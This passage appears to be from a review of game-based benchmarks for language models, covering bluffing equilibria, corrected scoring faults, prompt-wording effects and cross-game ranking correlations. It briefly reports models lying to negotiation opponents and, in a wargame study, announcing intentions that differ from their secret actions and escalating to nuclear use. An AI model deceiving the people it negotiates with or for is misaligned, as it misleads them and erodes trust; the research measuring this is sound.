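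In the bluffing game, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1. A player who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, and a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points to the opponent.

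The first release gave 0.340 as the equilibrium bluffing rate for players with a 1, 2 or 3. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had calculated it from payoffs that the software didn't use. When they solved the actual game, they found an equilibrium in which players with a 1 claim 5 or 6 equally often, players with a 2 claim 3 or 4 equally often, and everyone else tells the truth. In this equilibrium, players with a 1, 2 or 3 bluff 2/3 of the time on average.

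The claims of 6 show why this works. A player has a 1 and claims 6 with a probability of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and really has a 6 with a probability of 1/6. One claim of 6 in three is therefore a bluff, and a challenge earns an average of

4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0,

so the opponent gains nothing by challenging more or less often. There may be other equilibria with different bluffing rates, because the game isn't quite zero-sum: a tie pays out 2 points in total and any other comparison pays 3.

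The first release reported that the models' bluffing rate converged to within 4% of the target of 0.340. That target was wrong, and the corrected records show how the software's substitute moves could have made the models appear to reach it. In the last two rounds, the models gave 538 real answers with a 1, 2 or 3 and bluffed in about 277 of them, or 51.5%. Adding the 268 non-bluffing moves that the software substituted for empty answers lowers the rate to 34.4%, which is close to the target only by coincidence.

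A model can bluff at about the right overall rate but with the wrong numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 73% of the time when it held a 1, 2 or 3, near the equilibrium rate of 67%. But it bluffed with 50% of its 1s, 82% of its 2s and 88% of its 3s, while the equilibrium player always bluffs with a 1 or 2 and never with a 3. For every model with reliable data, a fixed bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as a fitted quantal response model, which suggests that the fitted values are a poor measure of strategic skill.

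In the word-matching game, two players start with different words and try to say the same word at the same time. A scoring fault always gave both players the same score, so every game counted as a draw and every model kept a rating of exactly 1500. The ratings would have been identical if every pair had failed, but the first release reported them as a sign that coordination was easy for the models. Coordination was in fact easy, since 99.6% of the 264 games without faulty answers ended in a match.

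The first release wrongly judged play in the prisoner's dilemma against backward induction, which requires players to know when the game will end. The prompt never told the models that every game lasted 15 rounds. Their steady cooperation, in about 90% of real answers even late in the game, was therefore not a failure to reason backwards from the end.

### How the wording changes the play

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested three descriptions of the bluffing game, all with the same payoffs. The original was worded in terms of claims and challenges, another was formal and academic, and the third contained little more than the payoffs. Each of two models played ten games against itself under each description. The table shows how often they bluffed with a 1, 2 or 3.

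| Model | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

GPT-4o-mini looks like a far more honest player than Claude Haiku 4.5 with the original wording, but the models are about equally willing to bluff with either of the other two wordings. A tester who used only one description could easily mistake a reaction to its wording for a lasting trait of the model.

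The experiment doesn't show which words mattered. Only the original used the word "bluff" and gave an example, yet it produced the least bluffing from GPT-4o-mini. The other two also displayed the range of legal claims above the player's number in each round, which may have drawn attention to the chance to bluff. Separating these causes would require changing one at a time.

The first release reported that neither model ever bluffed under the new descriptions. The analysis software tried to read the choices from a part of the record that was missing from those games, and it returned a rate of zero instead of an error.

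Extra help in a prompt can also lower a model's score. When Nie and colleagues showed Qwen3.5-9B three solved examples, its success rate on tables with two actions fell from 34% to 10%. They suggest that the model copied the examples' pattern instead of calculating. Whatever the reason, testers can't assume that a more helpful prompt shows a model's full ability.

Game Arena's prompts tell the models what to aim for. The chess prompt tells a model to play its strongest move, because it might otherwise play a friendly or entertaining game. The poker prompt, written with help from professional players, tells models to maximise their expected winnings, start from equilibrium play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. These instructions make a lack of effort less likely, but the poker prompt also gives the model some of the strategy. The poker results therefore show how well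 a model plays with expert advice, not whether it would have chosen that approach itself.

### How much thinking to allow

Many models can reason with more or less effort before they answer. In the *GENSTRAT* comparison described earlier, all four models won more with high effort. Each model played the same deals against the same opponents at both effort settings. The table shows how uncertain the gains are.

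| Model | Extra chips per game with high effort | 95% interval | Pairs of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.53 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | −0.31 to 1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | −1.83 to 2.00 | 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval may be too narrow, because its three games can't show much about how the gain varies from game to game.

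Still, gains of this size could change a ranking. GPT-5.4's estimated gain of 0.19 chips equals its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tournament. If one model runs on high effort and another on low effort, the difference in their scores may therefore come more from the settings than from the models.

Giving every model the same token limit isn't necessarily fair. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's benchmark limited every model to 1,024 tokens, which left some with no room to answer. Game Arena instead used each company's default settings and published the cost of each model's play. Its results show what a user would get with those settings, but they don't compare the models at equal effort.

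### What an evaluator should publish

Readers can detect most of these problems only if the evaluator publishes more than the scores. Pechon-Elkins and Chun released all their transcripts, with a record of which moves were valid, and listed the claims they had withdrawn. They plan to release the code that solves the game and corrects the data. The table gives a fuller set of checks.

| What to publish | What readers can learn from it |
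|---|---|
| Results on renamed, altered or newly generated games | Whether the score depends on recognising a famous game |
| Original answers beside the recorded moves | Whether the model really chose those moves |
| Rates of illegal, empty and substituted moves, by model and game | Whether errors explain a win or a playing style |
| The rules and payoffs that the software uses, with a solution where possible | Whether the target for good play is correct |
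| Exact prompts, with results for at least two wordings | Whether the ranking depends on the description |
| Token limits, time limits and effort settings | Whether every model had room to think and answer |
| Scores of very simple players | Whether a good score requires any strategy |

The simple players should include one that moves at random, one that always takes the same action and one that returns only empty answers. An evaluator can run all three before paying for any games between language models. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the player that returns empty answers would have beaten every cooperative opponent, making the fault obvious before the tournament began.

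## Does strength in one game predict strength elsewhere?

A company that wants a model to negotiate contracts has little use for a chess rating unless models that play chess well also tend to negotiate well. Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree even about how well strength in one game predicts strength in another. Their results are easiest to compare as rank correlations, which are +1 if two rankings put the same models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

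### Predicting play on new games

*GENSTRAT* ranked models on 50 generated betting games. It then predicted each model's strength on ten new games from the same generator, fixing the predictions before any matches on those games. Over 440 matches, the predicted and observed rankings had a correlation of 0.96 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.99). On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83 (0.65 to 0.95).

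The developers also built six games of other kinds, and ten models played them.

| New game | What players do | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives, steal cards, make accusations | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards, some of which count against them | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Decide when to end the game, possibly by bluffing | 0.84 |
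| Board game | Move pieces on hexagons with part of the map hidden | 0.79 |
| Market | Compete with products over repeated rounds | 0.78 |
| Negotiation | Agree on four terms of a contract | 0.82 |
| All six averaged | | 0.95 |

Better models might simply be better at everything, so the developers compared the results with LMArena, the successor to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard described earlier. Over these ten models, LMArena has a correlation of 0.72 both with the 50-game ranking and with the average of the new games. A partial correlation removes what two rankings share with a third:

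(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72²) ≈ 0.90.

The 50-game ranking predicts results in the new games well even among models with similar LMArena scores, though the interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00. The developers ran this check after seeing the results of their planned test, which used three of the six games and gave 0.98.

LMArena is a weak control, however, because it measures which chat answers people prefer. If careful reasoning helps in both sets of games but LMArena voters don't notice it, the partial correlation will be high even if the shared ability isn't specifically strategic. A score based on many difficult reasoning tests would be a better control.

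### Game Arena's diverging rankings

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that model strength is not consistent across Game Arena's three games. The table compares the ten models that played both chess and poker.

| Model | Chess rank | Poker rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| o3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
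| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 138. For n models, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 828 / 990 ≈ 0.16.

The same calculation gives 0.62 between chess and Werewolf and 0.21 between poker and Werewolf for the eight models that played all three games. Eight models are too few to estimate these values precisely. The 95% interval for chess and poker runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.7.

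Two models also have a large effect on all three correlations.

| Games compared | All shared models | Without the two Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and poker | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Chess and Werewolf | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Poker and Werewolf | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The Gemini models came first and second at chess and Werewolf but did much worse at poker. Luck doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro Preview's poker losses. But its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked near the top in GENSTRAT's betting games, so Gemini models don't seem to have a general weakness at betting.

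### Why do the two studies disagree?

Much of the gap arises because the 0.95 correlation is between two averages, one over 50 games and one over six, whereas Game Arena's correlations are between single games. Averaging cancels out many of a model's strengths and weaknesses in particular games. Correlations between pairs of GENSTRAT's six new games range from 0.47 to 0.85. Their mean is 0.68, which is much closer to Game Arena's mean of 0.33 but still well above it.

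Rankings also depend on the scoring method. When the developers ranked their models by matches won instead of chips, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.77 with the old one, even though both used the same matches. Game Arena scores poker by the amount won and chess by results, so its poker and chess rankings could differ even if the two games required identical skills.

The range of models also affects how well one ranking predicts another, because it is easier to predict that a frontier model will beat a weak one than to order the frontier models. GENSTRAT's models range from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, while Game Arena selected leading models from five companies. Among the five strongest of the ten models that played the new games, the correlation between the 50-game ranking and the average of the new games falls to 0.70. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about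 one time in nine. For single games, the correlation among these five models ranges from −0.40 on the board game to 0.70 on Hidden Agenda. Among the five weaker models, the correlation with the average is 0.90. The benchmark is therefore much better evidence of which tier a model belongs to than of which frontier model is best.

GENSTRAT's results may be consistent across games partly because the games share an engine. Every game gives the model a rulebook and a list of legal actions, so a model that handles long rulebooks well has an advantage in all of them. Game Arena also uses a common text format, but its chess and poker players have to work out which actions are legal, and its Werewolf players have to hold a conversation. Having the same models play chess and poker on GENSTRAT's engine would show how much the format matters. The current data can't show this because the two studies have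 no model in common.

Familiarity with chess explains less. It might account for some models' high chess ratings, but not for the low correlation between poker and Werewolf. GENSTRAT tested the equivalent explanation for betting games, that models win by recognising poker. After controlling for the games' complexity, it found that a game's resemblance to Kuhn or Leduc poker didn't predict how closely that game reproduced the overall ranking.

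Finally, some abilities do differ between games. In the 50 betting games, the variation in each model's performance around its own average is about a third as large as the variation between models' averages. Without Llama 3.3 70B, the proportion rises to about two-thirds, though its interval runs from 0.14 to 1.31. Both estimates exclude sampling noise. A tester can still get a fairly stable ranking from 12 games, since rankings from random sets of that size had a median correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking.

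### A shared pattern and local jaggedness

The developers also looked for patterns in which games suit which models. They took each model's strength on all 50 games, subtracted its average and put every model on the same scale. They then looked for the set of scores, one per game, that best explained the remaining variation. This set, called a factor, explained 38% of it. Noise alone would produce a figure above 33% only one time in twenty, so the pattern is probably real but not overwhelming.

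The calculation removes each model's average strength, so this factor should not be read as general strategic intelligence. It describes the games. Those with a high score help the stronger models and hurt the weaker ones, and they tend to be games in which the best action depends on what happens later in the deal. A second factor accounted for 16%, which is no more than chance would produce. Fifty games may be too few to detect weaker patterns.

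Two similar games can still produce very different results. The developers call this local jaggedness. For each model, they predicted its strength on each game from its results on the other 49, using a smooth function of the five complexity measures. Jaggedness is the size of the prediction errors after subtracting sampling noise:

J = √(variance of the errors − average sampling variance).

If the errors have a variance of 0.05 and sampling accounts for 0.04 of that, J is √0.01 = 0.1. J is measured in standard deviations of a game's payoff under random play.

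Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.35 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.17, while the other ten models scored 0.12 or less. The method can't resolve differences below about 0.1, so it separates Llama from the rest but provides little evidence about the order of the frontier models.

A model with a smooth profile across the betting games can also perform unevenly in other games. Claude Fable 5.1 had an estimated jaggedness of zero, but among the ten models that played the six new games, it ranked first at the board game and eighth at Hidden Agenda.

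### From games to negotiation

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on negotiation cases adapted from business-school courses. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds. Each privately knows how much it values every possible deal and what it will get if the talks fail. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $100 and a buyer will pay no more than $140. If they agree on $130, the deal creates $40 of surplus and the seller gets $30 of it, or 75%. The main ranking is based on these shares, adjusted for role and for who speaks first.

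Six of the models also appear in Game Arena. The first column of correlations below uses their negotiation ratings without extra planning software. The second uses scores from a separate exercise in which two copies of a model negotiate a job offer. The score is how much of the possible joint surplus they create.

| Game Arena ranking | Claiming a share | Creating joint surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.49 | 0.89 |
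| Poker | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Werewolf | −0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the 0.89 correlation is statistically significant by itself, and chance would produce at least one positive result that strong among six correlations about one time in ten. Chess and multi-part job offers both reward exact calculation, which might explain the link. It's more surprising that Werewolf, the game with the most conversation, is no better a predictor than chess. But six models are too few to rule out a useful relationship, especially when four of them had nearly equal negotiation ratings.

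Models' rankings vary even among negotiation games. GPT-5 was clearly the best at negotiating a single price, but when several terms were negotiable, Claude Opus 4.5 came first and GPT-5 came fourth. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a reproduction study, also found that models' performance varied inconsistently across negotiation games.

In GENSTRAT's negotiation, the 50-game ranking predicted a model's own earnings (0.82) better than the joint value of its deals (0.54). This makes sense, because players in the betting games gain only by taking chips from an opponent. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

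General tests may predict negotiation about as well as games do. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) had models bargain as buyers and sellers in consumer markets. Their combined negotiation score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at 0.87 with a mathematics test. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) also found that models with higher general test scores tended to do better in a buy-and-sell game, though not always. Anyone using a game to predict negotiation therefore has to show that it adds information beyond these tests, which are cheaper to run.

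One strategic trait does not necessarily predict another. Affonso found that models that cooperated often in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less when bargaining.

### Simulated businesses, forecasts and crises

Several tests have models run a simulated business. In the Arena version of Vending-Bench 2, competing agents each operate one vending machine for a simulated year. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that such tests mainly score the accumulated economic result, which does little to explain why an agent succeeded. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that recent evaluations found frontier models write coherent business strategies but struggle to adapt and to respond to competitors. Neither finding shows whether models that play games well also run businesses well, which would require testing the same models on both. The closest evidence is from GENSTRAT's market, with a correlation of 0.78,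 but that market is itself a game.

Better evidence that results in simulated worlds can track results in the real one comes from forecasting rather than play. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models written reports on a simulated city, an epidemic and FreeCiv, a strategy game played by five computer-controlled civilisations. The models predicted what would happen next, and the researchers replayed most situations 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. The models' scores correlated at 0.90 and 0.86 with their scores on two existing forecasting benchmarks.

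Most of that agreement may reflect general capability. The scores correlated at 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. After Lee and colleagues controlled for the index, both correlations with the forecasting benchmarks stayed positive, but their intervals included zero. General capability also predicted performance on some forecasts much better than on others. On questions whose answers were neither very likely nor very unlikely, the correlation with the index was 0.80 for the city and only 0.18 for FreeCiv.

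*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows how much a change of situation can matter. Three models played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, twelve of which had an explicit deadline. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The table omits the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
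|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne sees parallels with an earlier series of prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it badly hurt their scores. GPT-5.2 was similarly restrained in the open-ended crises, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. It used them in every crisis with a deadline, so an evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it both weak and peaceful.

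GPT-5.2's opponents made this mistake too. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 had a commanding lead on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. With so few games, the reversals are only borderline statistically significant. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the reversals.

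### What high and low scores say about deployment

A high score shows that a model can choose well under the conditions of the test. If the score is an average over many varied games, it is also a reason to expect above-average play in other contests with clear rules and payoffs. An evaluator concerned about misuse should assume that users can access this ability after deployment, because they could give the model instructions similar to those in the test.

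A high score doesn't show how a model will use its ability. Zhu and colleagues found that negotiators who lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share. AI judges put Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate at 40% and Grok 4's at 11%, although the two had almost the same negotiation rating. A business that cares about its reputation would need to measure lying separately.

A score also applies only to the version of the model tested. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations.

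A low score is a good reason not to use a model in a very similar setting without further testing. But it doesn't show that the model will be harmless or incapable elsewhere, as GPT-5.2's change under deadlines illustrates. Adding better software around a model can also reveal ability that a test missed. When Zhu and colleagues added modules for tracking the negotiation and planning ahead, pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 went from 80% to 90% of the possible joint surplus.

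Testers can predict more from a low score when they can identify the error behind it. In FreeCiv, Lee and colleagues found that models underestimated how large quantities could become over long periods. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25%. The same error appeared in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States.

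Small changes to the available choices can alter behaviour even when the task looks the same. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites a human example from the Dictator Game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. People became less generous when they could also take money. Before relying on a game score, an evaluator should therefore run at least a small trial with the options, deadlines and instructions that the deployed model will face.
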